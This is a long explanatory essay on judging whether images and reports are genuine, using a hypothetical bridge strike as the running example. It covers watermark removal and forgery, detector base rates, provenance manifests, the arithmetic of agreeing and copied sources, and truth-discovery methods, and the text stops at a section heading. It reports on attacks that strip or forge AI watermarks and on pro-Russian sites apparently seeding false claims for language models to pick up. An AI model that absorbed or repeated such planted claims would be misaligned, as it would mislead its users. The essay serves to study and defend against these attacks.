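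The case is less complete for images, because a forger may need the picture to keep showing a particular face or bridge, which limits the changes they can make. In practice, attackers have removed image watermarks without exactly meeting the theorem's conditions. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, cites attacks that removed them almost perfectly with little loss of quality. The theorem does not rule out watermarks that survive ordinary handling, as the one on the fake McConnell picture survived screenshots. Such watermarks still reveal fakes made by people who don't try to remove them.

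In April 2026 a developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID from 200 Gemini images. Weatherbed reports in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that the developer said he could strip the watermark from generated pictures and insert it into others. Google replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", but its quoted statement does not address insertion. Weatherbed did not test the tool, but doubted that it allowed unskilled people to add or remove watermarks. Aloshdenny conceded that he had only confused the detector, not deleted the watermark.

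In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove a weakness in one of the scores SynthID-Text uses to detect watermarks, and describe an attack that exploits it.

### Real photographs that test as AI

Adding a false watermark could do more harm than removing a real one. A fake whose watermark has been removed looks like any other unmarked picture, so a careful checker draws no conclusion from it. But a forged AI watermark on a real photograph looks like strong evidence that the photograph is fake, especially to people who trust watermarks. An army that had struck the bridge could add such a watermark to a genuine photograph of the damage, repost it, and invite everyone to run the detector.

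Such manipulation, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, makes real content test as synthetic or synthetic content test as real. The simplest version requires no forgery. Someone uploads the real photograph of the bridge to an AI editing tool and has it erase a pebble. The tool correctly adds its watermark and signs a manifest stating that AI modified the picture. A detector that reads only the watermark then labels the photograph as AI-generated or modified, and most viewers will not learn that the only change was the removal of a pebble. In another version, someone asks an AI system for a close imitation of the photograph, then cites the detector's correct result for the imitation as evidence against the original.

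Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers a thumbnail of the original and the area that AI changed. That should help against the pebble trick if the manifest survives and the editing tool recorded the details. It would not help against a watermark that someone transplanted into the pixels.

Detectors can mislabel real photographs even when no one is trying to fool them. In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Without that correction, the politicians would have had to dispute a result from the company that also makes the generator.

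Forgers can also shift the blame from one AI company to another. Image generators leave unintended traces in their pictures, and investigators use these to try to identify the model. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh attacked 14 such methods, using images from 12 generators. When attackers knew the generator's inner workings, their success rate at removing the traces was often above 80%. Simple attacks without that knowledge succeeded just over half the time. Forging another model's traces was harder, but half of the generators were vulnerable to it.

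### What a 70% detector score is worth

When a picture has neither a manifest nor a watermark, a checker can try an AI detector, a program trained to tell generated images from real ones. It typically returns a score, but "70% AI" does not necessarily mean there is a 70% chance that the picture is fake.

Suppose the developer tested the detector on 1,000 AI images and 1,000 real ones, and that 70 of the AI images and 30 of the real ones scored about 70%. In that test, an image with this score had a 70% chance of being AI-generated. But AI images rarely make up half of a picture editor's inbox, as they did in the test. If 100 of the editor's 2,000 images are AI-generated and the detector performs as it did in the test, about 7 of the AI images and 57 of the real ones will get this score. Only 7 of those 64 images, or 11%, are AI-generated.

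| Share of AI images among incoming pictures | Chance that a picture scoring 70% is AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 95% |

The detector adds the same evidence in every row. An AI picture is 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely as a real one to get this score. This likelihood ratio is modest evidence, which should make an editor look more closely at a picture but can't support an accusation of fakery.

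The calculation also assumes that the incoming pictures resemble the test pictures, and they often don't. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for detectors on images that had been re-digitised, for example by photographing a screen. Most of the detectors lost accuracy on these images, and one called DRCT scored 64.3% on them, compared with 89.6% overall. The head of ZeroGPT, a detection company, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all make real images test as AI, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these qualities. A genuine photograph of the bridge might well have them too. If real war photographs get a score of 70% as often as AI images do, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score is not evidence either way.

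Microsoft's researchers tentatively estimate that their own detectors are about 95% accurate on images from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. But they point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, which makes them less likely to question the fakes it misses.

### Linking manifest, watermark and fingerprint

Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, proposes combining the signals so that one can make up for the loss of another. Its report adds a third signal, the fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a picture's general appearance. Unlike a digest, a fingerprint usually survives small edits and compression. This also makes it less exact, since two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

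Suppose a company generates an image in its own data centre. It attaches a signed manifest, keeps a copy of the manifest in a database, hides an identification number in the image as a watermark, and stores the fingerprint. Both the number and the fingerprint point to the stored manifest. When someone later submits a copy of the image, the checking software proceeds as follows:

1. It looks for a manifest on the file and checks the signature and the digest. If both are valid, it can stop.
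2. Otherwise it reads the watermark, retrieves the stored manifest, and compares the digest in it with the file's.
3. If that fails, it looks for a matching fingerprint, which a person then needs to examine.

Each check can succeed, fail or hit an error, such as a database that doesn't respond. Young and colleagues list 60 combinations of results and rate how much confidence each deserves.

| What the checks find | Combinations | Confidence |
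|---|---|---|
| The file's own manifest is valid and matches it exactly | 16 | High |
| The file has no matching manifest, but its watermark leads to a stored one that matches exactly | 4 | High |
| The watermark leads to a stored manifest that doesn't match the file | 10 | Low |
| Neither route works, but the fingerprint matches an entry | 18 | Lowest |
| No usable result | 12 | None |

All 20 high-confidence combinations require an exact match with a signed manifest. The watermark only helps find a lost manifest, and the fingerprint never produces high confidence alone. If a messaging app has compressed the picture, the digest no longer matches, and the best possible result is low confidence. The scheme can therefore recover manifests for files that have lost their metadata but are otherwise intact, but it is much less useful for the altered copies that circulate on social media.

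Young and colleagues suggest showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping the rest for forensic investigators. This would prevent a watermark result alone from discrediting the photograph with the missing pebble. It would also leave many genuine pictures without a result, and the researchers worry that people will come to distrust those pictures. They expect sophisticated attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat all three methods.

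### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

The procedure stops at the first step if the manifest is valid, so it never reads a watermark that might contradict the manifest. *Authenticated Contradictions*, a paper published in March 2026, demonstrates this problem. The researchers generated 500 images with an AI model and added Pixel Seal watermarks. They then signed each image with two manifests, one disclosing that AI had created the image and the other recording only an edit in a photo editor. The second manifest was misleading but valid, because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image.

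The public Content Credentials checking site identified a sample image as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, and as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. The site warned that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had issued their own certificate, but a trusted certificate would have removed that warning. The site did not check for the watermark. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, fears this kind of false confidence in content that a system has marked as genuine.

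The proposed remedy is a check that reads both signals and raises an alarm when a valid manifest doesn't mention AI but the pixels contain an AI watermark. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including versions that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The perfect score mostly reflects how well the Pixel Seal watermark survived, since the rest of the check simply compares the two signals. If an attacker removed the watermark, the check would not detect a conflict.

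The joint check also has a weakness that the experiment did not test. It relies on the watermark being genuine, so a real photograph with a forged watermark and a valid editing manifest would count as an "authenticated fake". The conflict between watermark and manifest shows that something is wrong, but an investigator still has to work out which one is misleading.

### Several checks on one file

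The study describes manifests and watermarks as technically independent, meaning that neither check uses the other's result. Corroboration requires more than that, because two checks can run separately and still go wrong for the same reason. In Microsoft's scheme, one company creates the manifest, the watermark and the fingerprint, and all three lead to a record in its database. If that record contains a false statement, all three will lead the checker to it. Jia and colleagues warn that two apparently independent signals can fail together when someone regenerates a picture with AI, and that their agreement is informative only if the checker understands what both depend on.

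A watermark check and a detector trained on the accidental traces of AI generation look for different things, so if both indicate AI, the case is stronger than with either alone. But heavy compression can damage the evidence both rely on.

Together, the checks count as at most one source on whether someone struck the bridge at 14:00, because they all examine the same file.

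## How much agreement between sources proves

*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a 1946 passage in which the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagines several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Lewis accepts that each report may be weak evidence and that the event may be unlikely. But witnesses who tell the truth agree without coincidence, while false witnesses could tell any of a very large number of stories and would hardly ever hit on the same one. Lewis compares that coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot several times in a row.

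### The multiplication rule

Witnesses' reports have likelihood ratios, just as detector scores do, which makes it possible to put Lewis's argument into numbers. It helps to work in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

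For two reports, A and B, the likelihood ratio is P(A and B | true) / P(A and B | false). If the sources are independent, the top and bottom of this fraction each split into a product, so

P(A and B | true) / P(A and B | false) = [P(A | true) / P(A | false)] × [P(B | true) / P(B | false)]

The likelihood ratios of independent sources therefore multiply.

Suppose an investigator thinks, before any reports arrive, that there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone struck the bridge at 14:00, which is odds of 1 to 99. Each of three sources is certain to report a real strike and has a 10% chance of reporting one that never happened. Each report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1, or 10, and multiplies the odds by 10. One report raises the probability to only 9%, and two raise it to 50%. Three raise the odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%.

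Genuine sources sometimes miss events that happened, so a source that contradicts the others weakens the case without destroying it. In an example from *A defense of Columbo* (2010), two witnesses report a white ball and a third, initially considered just as reliable, reports a black one. The calculated confidence is 83% in the first two witnesses' accounts and 76% in the third's.

The rule depends on the witnesses being independent, and witnesses who never conferred may still not be. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, imagine a murder inquiry in which one witness reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but if all three witnesses saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest, the reports support nothing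 beyond the jacket. Likewise, if three people saw only smoke but reported a strike, a fallen span and a blocked road, their reports would corroborate only the smoke.

### One forger behind every source

Now suppose that if nobody struck the bridge, there is a probability c that one forger controls all the sources and makes each of them report a strike. Otherwise the sources err separately, each with probability q. There are then two ways for all n sources to report a strike that never happened:

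- The forger controls them, with probability c.
- No forger controls them, with probability 1 − c, and all n make the same mistake separately, with probability qⁿ.

Adding these together gives

P(all n agree | false) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

With c at 1%, q at 10% and three sources, this is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.01099. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.01099, or about 91, down from 1,000. The probability of a strike drops from 91% to about 48%.

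Adding more sources doesn't solve this problem. As n grows, qⁿ shrinks towards zero but c stays the same, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/c, which here is 100. Even an unlimited number of agreeing sources would leave the investigator with odds of 100 to 99, a probability barely above 50%.

| Agreeing sources | No common forger | c = 0.1% | c = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
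| 2 | 50% | 48% | 34% |
| 3 | 91% | 83% | 48% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 100% | 91% | 50% |

With three sources and a c of 1%, the claim has a 48% probability of being true. A fourth source of the same kind, which the forger could also control, would raise that only to 50%. Evidence that halved c would instead raise it to 63%. A fourth source with the same 10% error rate but out of the forger's reach would raise it to 90%, because its likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies that of all the existing evidence.

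A small c is also hard to detect from the sources' record. When there has been no strike, any one source reports one about 11% of the time. If one source has made a false report, the chance that another has too is 18%, which doesn't look very different. But if three have, the chance that a fourth has too is 92%. Someone who compared the sources only in pairs could easily conclude that they were nearly independent.

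The ceiling applies to the likelihood ratio, not to the final probability. If other evidence already put the chance of a strike at 50%, the same group of sources could raise it to 99%. But an investigator who starts at 1% and becomes 95% sure because many sources agree is assuming, perhaps without realising it, that c is below about 1 in 1,900. Usually nobody can measure c that precisely, and the 1% here is only an illustration. The same limit applies when sources share a failure other than a forger, such as a fault in software they all use or a blind spot common to several AI monitors.

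### When unanimity is a warning

The bridge sources never miss a real strike, so confidence levels off as they accumulate. When witnesses are more fallible, confidence can fall as more of them agree. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models police line-ups using an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52% of the time. It estimates that a witness would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. It also assumes that 1 line-up in 100 is so badly run that each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

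If the suspect starts with a 50% chance of being guilty, three unanimous witnesses raise it to about 94%, the highest it gets, while ten raise it to only about 59%. In a fair line-up, all ten witnesses would pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, because each of them misses him nearly half the time. In a biased line-up, they would all pick him about a third of the time. Unanimity among ten witnesses therefore suggests bias, and picks from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt. The model is crude, since it makes every line-up either fair or heavily biased for all the witnesses. Within it, though, ten unanimous witnesses would be weaker evidence than three even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 were biased.

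Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. This connection is weaker than the arithmetic, because the Talmud gives a different reason for the rule. It says the court had to delay sentence overnight in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The judges also talked to each other, so they were not independent.

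Their example from cryptography is closer to the bridge example. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a non-prime at most one time in four, so a program repeats it until the chance of error is negligible, typically 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10 trillion after a month on a computer without error correction, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the target. Their formula for the total error is the bridge formula with q set to 1/4 and c as the chance of the memory error. Repeating the test more times doesn't reduce c, but using memory that corrects its own errors does.

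### Sources that are worthless one at a time

Lewis thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that they needed none, because enough agreement between independent witnesses would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that this was wrong for two witnesses who report the same thing. Olsson's 2002 paper *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* extended the proof to witnesses who report different things.

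The proof assumes that the witnesses are independent and that one report alone does not change the probability of the claim. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so multiplying the ratios of any number of these reports still gives 1.

Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith. Twenty witnesses independently name Smith. If none of them has any credibility, the chance that Smith did it remains 10%.

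This seems absurd because we tend to picture witnesses who are as likely to be truth-tellers as liars, and the testimony of such witnesses does have value. A truth-teller names Smith whenever Smith is guilty. A liar who picks a wrong name at random has nine to choose from, so he names an innocent Smith one time in nine. For a witness who is equally likely to be either, the likelihood ratio is therefore 9. One such witness naming Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. To be worthless, a witness would have to be nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

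In *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, Duddy (2013) shows that the result does not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. To see how this might work with the bridge, suppose that two callers each report a strike half the time, whether or not one happened, and that anyone who reports a strike also says which of the bridge's ten spans fell. After a real strike, both callers have seen which span fell, and each names it if they report the strike. If there was no strike, each caller who reports one picks a span at random. A single report that the seventh span fell is no evidence of a strike, because to someone who doesn't know which span fell, that report is equally probable with or without a strike. But if both callers name the seventh span, the pair of reports is ten times as probable after a real strike as without one.

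The theorem doesn't cover this case because its independence condition fails. Even if we already know there was a strike, one caller's answer predicts the other's. Two callers who had read the same false post would also agree, so an investigator has to rule out a common origin before giving the detail much weight.

Huemer later changed his mind about what the theorem showed. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he argues that BonJour needs only a weaker kind of independence. Once one witness has made a claim, the other must be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. He also redefines a worthless report as one that leaves the claim's probability unchanged when the other witness does not back it up. Agreement can then raise that probability. But under these conditions, a report heard before the other witness has spoken must also raise it slightly, because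 the other witness may still agree. Huemer's solution therefore gives each report some of the individual credibility that Lewis asked for.

In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) accepts the theorem but denies that each report must affect an investigator's beliefs when it arrives. Poston once dismissed a strange shadow in a child's bedroom, and then a toddler's playful talk of a snake. When a six-year-old also mentioned a snake a few days later, Poston searched the room and found one. The multiplication rule can account for this if each incident had a likelihood ratio slightly above 1 that Poston had overlooked. On either account, it is a mistake to discard weak reports just because none is convincing alone.

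*Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston 2021) turns to a model that scores sets of beliefs by how many explanatory links they satisfy, without using probabilities. With one report from an unknown witness, "truthful" and "misleading" tie at two points each, but agreement between several witnesses can break the tie. The model captures BonJour's intuition, though an investigator can't use its scores to work out how likely the strike is.

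### Why an odd detail counts for more

Smith's case also shows why agreement on something unlikely can be so persuasive. Keep the witnesses who are equally likely to be truth-tellers or liars, and change only the number of suspects:

| Equally likely suspects | Before any report | One witness names Smith | Two witnesses name Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
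| 100 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

With 100 suspects, Smith's guilt is least likely before any testimony but most likely after both witnesses name Smith. After one witness, it is equally likely in every row, because adding suspects lowers Smith's starting probability but also makes a liar less likely to name Smith, and the two effects cancel exactly. The second witness raises the probability most with 100 suspects, because two liars are much less likely to pick the same name out of 99 than out of nine. Bovens and Hartmann discuss this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in their chapter *Testimony* (2003).

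Agreement on an obvious detail proves little for the same reason. Any liar would say that the bridge was in daylight at 14:00. A guesser is also more likely to choose the middle span than the one at the far end, so agreement on the end span is better evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely false witnesses are to agree on the detail, not on how rare the detail is in the world.

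The effect has limits. Smith's guilt was improbable only because there were many other suspects. Olsson gives the example of two witnesses who say that a dog died of witchcraft. That claim is improbable because it conflicts with nearly everything we know, and there may not be enough other stories they could have told to make up for that. Philosophers disagree about how far the reasoning extends. In *Too odd (not) to be true?*, Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues (2002) replied to Olsson's criticism of an earlier version of the reasoning by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. Olsson accepted their improvements to his model but not their defence of Cohen.

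### Coherent stories and probable ones

So far the witnesses have mostly said the same thing. More often, an investigator has reports of different facts that fit together, such as a flash, a fallen span and a traffic jam. Philosophers call this fit coherence and have tried to measure it. Olsson compares two measures for a pair of reports, A and B:

- **Overlap:** P(A and B) / P(A or B). This measures how far the reports agree, and equals 1 whenever they say exactly the same thing.
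- **Shogenji's measure:** P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]. This measures how striking the agreement is.

If two witnesses blame Smith, one of ten equally likely suspects, the overlap is 1 and Shogenji's measure is 10. If both say only that the culprit was Smith, Jones or Brown, the overlap is still 1 but Shogenji's measure falls to about 3.3.

Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even when the witnesses are independent and have some credibility.

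Bovens and Hartmann use the example of a body hidden on a grid over Tokyo, and a version with three witnesses shows the difficulty. The grid has 100 squares, each equally likely to contain the body. Each witness names an area, and all three areas include the same five squares. In the scattered case, 80 other squares each lie in just one witness's area. In the clustered case, 20 other squares each lie in two witnesses' areas. Nobody names the remaining squares.

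| Likelihood ratio of each report | Chance the body is in the five shared squares: scattered | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 71% |
| 2 | 19% | 21% |

With good witnesses, the scattered reports make the five shared squares more probable than the other set of reports does. If the body is in a square that only one witness named, the other two must both be wrong, which is rare, whereas a square that two witnesses named requires just one mistake. With poor witnesses, double mistakes are common enough for those 80 squares to matter, and the order reverses. A measure based only on the content of the reports must rank the two sets the same way however good the witnesses are, so it will sometimes rank the less probable set higher. Bovens and Hartmann's proof relies on such reversals. They conclude that coherence gives only a partial ranking, in which some pairs of stories cannot be ranked.

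In Olsson's proof, two witnesses say exactly the same thing, and the prior probability of their claim varies. Both proofs depend on what "other things being equal" means, and critics have proposed stricter definitions under which the proofs fail. Huemer also objects to measuring coherence from content alone, because such a measure can't distinguish two witnesses who each make a claim once from one witness who makes it twice.

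Coherence still has some value as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations in which greater coherence usually went with greater probability, for almost every established measure of coherence. But those results concern independent sources. A forger who writes all the reports can choose how coherent to make them, and Olsson notes that a good novel may be far more coherent than reality.

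### When different kinds of evidence beat repetition

Many philosophers have held that varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than the same amount of similar evidence, other things being equal. Landes (2021) calls this the variety of evidence thesis and lists several studies that found exceptions. According to Claveau and Grenier, some scholars thought they could prove the thesis until Bovens and Hartmann published a model that challenged it.

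Two reports from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one report from each of two instruments, because repetition can show that the instrument works. Suppose a cheap vibration sensor has only a 10% chance of working. A working sensor is always right, while a broken one signals a strike at random in one reading out of ten. Two signals from the same sensor have a likelihood ratio of about 12 in favor of a strike, compared with only 4.5 for one signal from each of two such sensors. A broken sensor would rarely give two false signals in a row, so the second signal is good evidence that the sensor works.

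This depends on the broken sensor making a new random error each time. If it were stuck on "strike", a second reading would add nothing. Forgery is much more like the stuck sensor, because a forged video is still forged however often someone watches it, and a forger who controls a witness can make that witness repeat the story. Repeating one kind of evidence gains little against a forger.

Different kinds of evidence can also rule out different explanations. Ten more traffic sensors couldn't show whether a bridge had been struck or just closed by police, but a satellite image of a broken span would rule out a mere closure.

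Using different kinds of sources also raises the limit on how much their agreement can prove. Suppose an investigator has many online videos and many satellite images from several companies, and each group has its own 1% chance of a shared failure. Neither group alone can provide a likelihood ratio above 100, however many items it contains. But if the two failures are independent, the combined ratio can reach 10,000, which is enough to raise the investigator's original probability from 1% to 99%.

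Someone, such as a government, may still be able to control both groups. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000, and the probability of a strike drops to about 90%.

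## Copied, planted and colluding sources

Investigators can rarely measure the chance that one person controls several sources, but they can look for signs that the reports share an origin. Shared origins are often innocent. Suppose a local news site reports the strike on the bridge because its editor saw one post on X. A national newspaper cites the local site, and a Wikipedia editor cites the newspaper. Months later, the local editor checks the old story against Wikipedia and finds it seemingly confirmed. In circular reporting like this, every article names a source, but a reader who follows the citations goes in a loop and never reaches anyone who saw the bridge.

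Articles that repeat the post have a combined likelihood ratio no higher than that of the post alone, however many there are. Schellmann and colleagues mention the "two-source rule", one of the standards newsrooms use to guard against error, but the rule fails if both sources relied on the same post.

### Planting a claim on many websites

A propagandist can create the same illusion deliberately. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that present themselves as news services for particular countries and regions. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, has counted more than 5.8 million articles published on 87 of the network's sites since 2014. According to ISD's *Link by link* (2025), the network mostly republishes posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, along with articles from Russian state media.

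*Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group DFRLab, found that the network's articles mention the Russian agencies TASS and RIA Novosti more than any other news organisations. TASS has 136,000 mentions and RIA Novosti has 99,000. DFRLab also found that the network relies heavily on machine translation, so the same claim in French, German and English may come from a single Telegram post.

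Outside sites then make the claim look more respectable by linking to it. ISD found 919 that had linked to the network's articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one page from each of the 303 sites that published in English. Writers treated the Pravda article as a credible source on 81% of those pages and explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation on only 3%. Politico and Forbes were among the sites that treated the articles as credible. Even a link in a debunking can help the network, because search engines treat links as a sign of relevance. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia pages have cited the network too.

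### How often chatbots repeat planted claims

Few people visit the network's own sites. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports a warning from the American Sunlight Project, a research group, that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than readers. In theory, false articles could enter the text that developers use to train language models, or the search results that chatbots consult. Researchers call this LLM (large language model) grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers.

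Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute that figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and counting answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to four chatbots repeatedly, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists.

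*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study by the Global Disinformation Index, tested two models on claims that pro-Kremlin sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely mentioned. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and each repeated the claim in about 70% of them, though many of those answers attributed the claim or cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%.

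One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact. Claude made the check that circular reporting calls for by tracing every report it had found to Russian state media quoting the Russian defence ministry, and it said it could find no independent confirmation.

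When an event is fabricated, there is nearly always a data void at first, meaning that little reliable information about it can be found online. Reputable outlets seldom report that a particular village has not fallen or that a particular bridge is still standing, so the first search results may all support the lie. Their agreement is poor evidence when people who knew the claim was false had no reason to publish anything.

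The largest audit, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), found a much smaller problem overall. It put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. A July 2026 study by the British think tank Demos had results in between. It tested five models on claims from a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). The models treated the group's material as legitimate or endorsed it in 16.6% of answers, and rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52%. OpenAI objected that the study had used a retired model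 that was never the public ChatGPT.

The researchers chose different questions and counted different things as repetition, so these percentages do not form a trend. They are consistent with a risk that is low on average but much higher for obscure claims that only propagandists have covered. None of the studies measured how many people came to believe anything false.

Developers can block known propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers kept the Pravda network out of its training data. GDI tested blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Without the block, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared for one. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed between the two conditions, at 10 and 13. A claim from a blocked site can still reach the model through other sites that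 have repeated it.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

A blocklist also depends on someone having identified the sites. Computer scientists working on truth discovery, the problem of deciding what to believe when databases conflict, have tried to judge sources from their answers alone. This is circular in its own way. A source is reliable if its answers are usually true, but the program has to decide which answers are true by looking at which sources are reliable. It therefore starts with a guess and improves both estimates in turn:

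1. Assume that every source is equally accurate.
2. Calculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to accurate sources.
3. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures settle.

The weights are likelihood ratios. Suppose a question has n possible wrong answers and a mistaken source picks one at random. A source with accuracy A gives the right answer with probability A, and any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − A)/n. The likelihood ratio for its answer against any rival is therefore nA/(1 − A). If n is 5, a source that is right 97% of the time has a weight of about 162, compared with 7.5 for a source that is right 60% of the time and 3.3 for one that is right 40%. If these three sources work independently and give three different answers, the most accurate source's answer has a 92% chance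 of being right.

Copying can ruin this procedure. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, give an example in which five databases list the employers of five computer scientists:

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
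| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

Source 1 is right about everyone. Sources 4 and 5 copied Source 3, and Source 5 added a mistake of its own, so a majority vote gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. If a program then graded the sources against the majority's answers, Sources 3 and 4 would score 100% and Source 1 only 40%. Giving more weight to the higher-scoring sources in the next round would reinforce the errors. Dong and colleagues report that TruthFinder, an earlier program that weighted sources by accuracy, accepted everything in Source 3.

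### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

To detect copying, investigators can compare the sources' errors. Two good sources will often give the same true answer without copying but, like Lewis's false witnesses, they will rarely make the same mistake independently.

Suppose every source is right 80% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other source. Dong and colleagues' formulas then give these probabilities for a single question:

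| What two sources do | If independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | 40.2 |
| Give different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | 0.2 |

Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two, so the ratio for copying is 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.07. An investigator who began with even odds would put the chance of copying at 6%. Sources 3 and 4 share two true answers and three false ones, which gives a ratio of more than 90,000. The ratio for Sources 3 and 5 is still about 16,000, even though they disagree about Stonebraker.

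Even bad sources seldom make the same mistake by chance. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources are right only 20% of the time, but they are about 49 times as likely to share a particular false answer if one copies from the other than if neither does.

The calculation requires knowing which answers are false, but the program is meant to determine that. Dong and colleagues therefore add copy detection to the loop. In the first round, the program has not yet established that Sources 1 and 2 agree only on true answers, so it puts the probability of copying at 87% between those two and 99% between each pair among Sources 3, 4 and 5. It then reduces the weight of each vote according to the probability that the source copied it. For Halevy's employer, Google gets 1.30 votes from Sources 1 and 2, and Washington gets 1.24 from Sources 3, 4 and 5. With that answer corrected,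 copying between Sources 1 and 2 looks much less likely, and Google leads by 1.85 to 1.25 in the second round.

Carey's case takes longer because only one source is right. When the program also estimates accuracy, Source 1 gradually gains weight, and the program picks UC Irvine in the fourth round. After eleven rounds, it estimates the sources' accuracy at 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, close to the true values of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

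*Data Fusion* (2015), by the same researchers, tested the method on real data from 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books. The results were checked against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote among the bookshops was right for 71% of those books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also considering the shops' accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89%. The ten shops that others seemed to copy most were not especially reliable, and a vote among them alone was right only 58% of the time.

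### When the forger rewrites the copies

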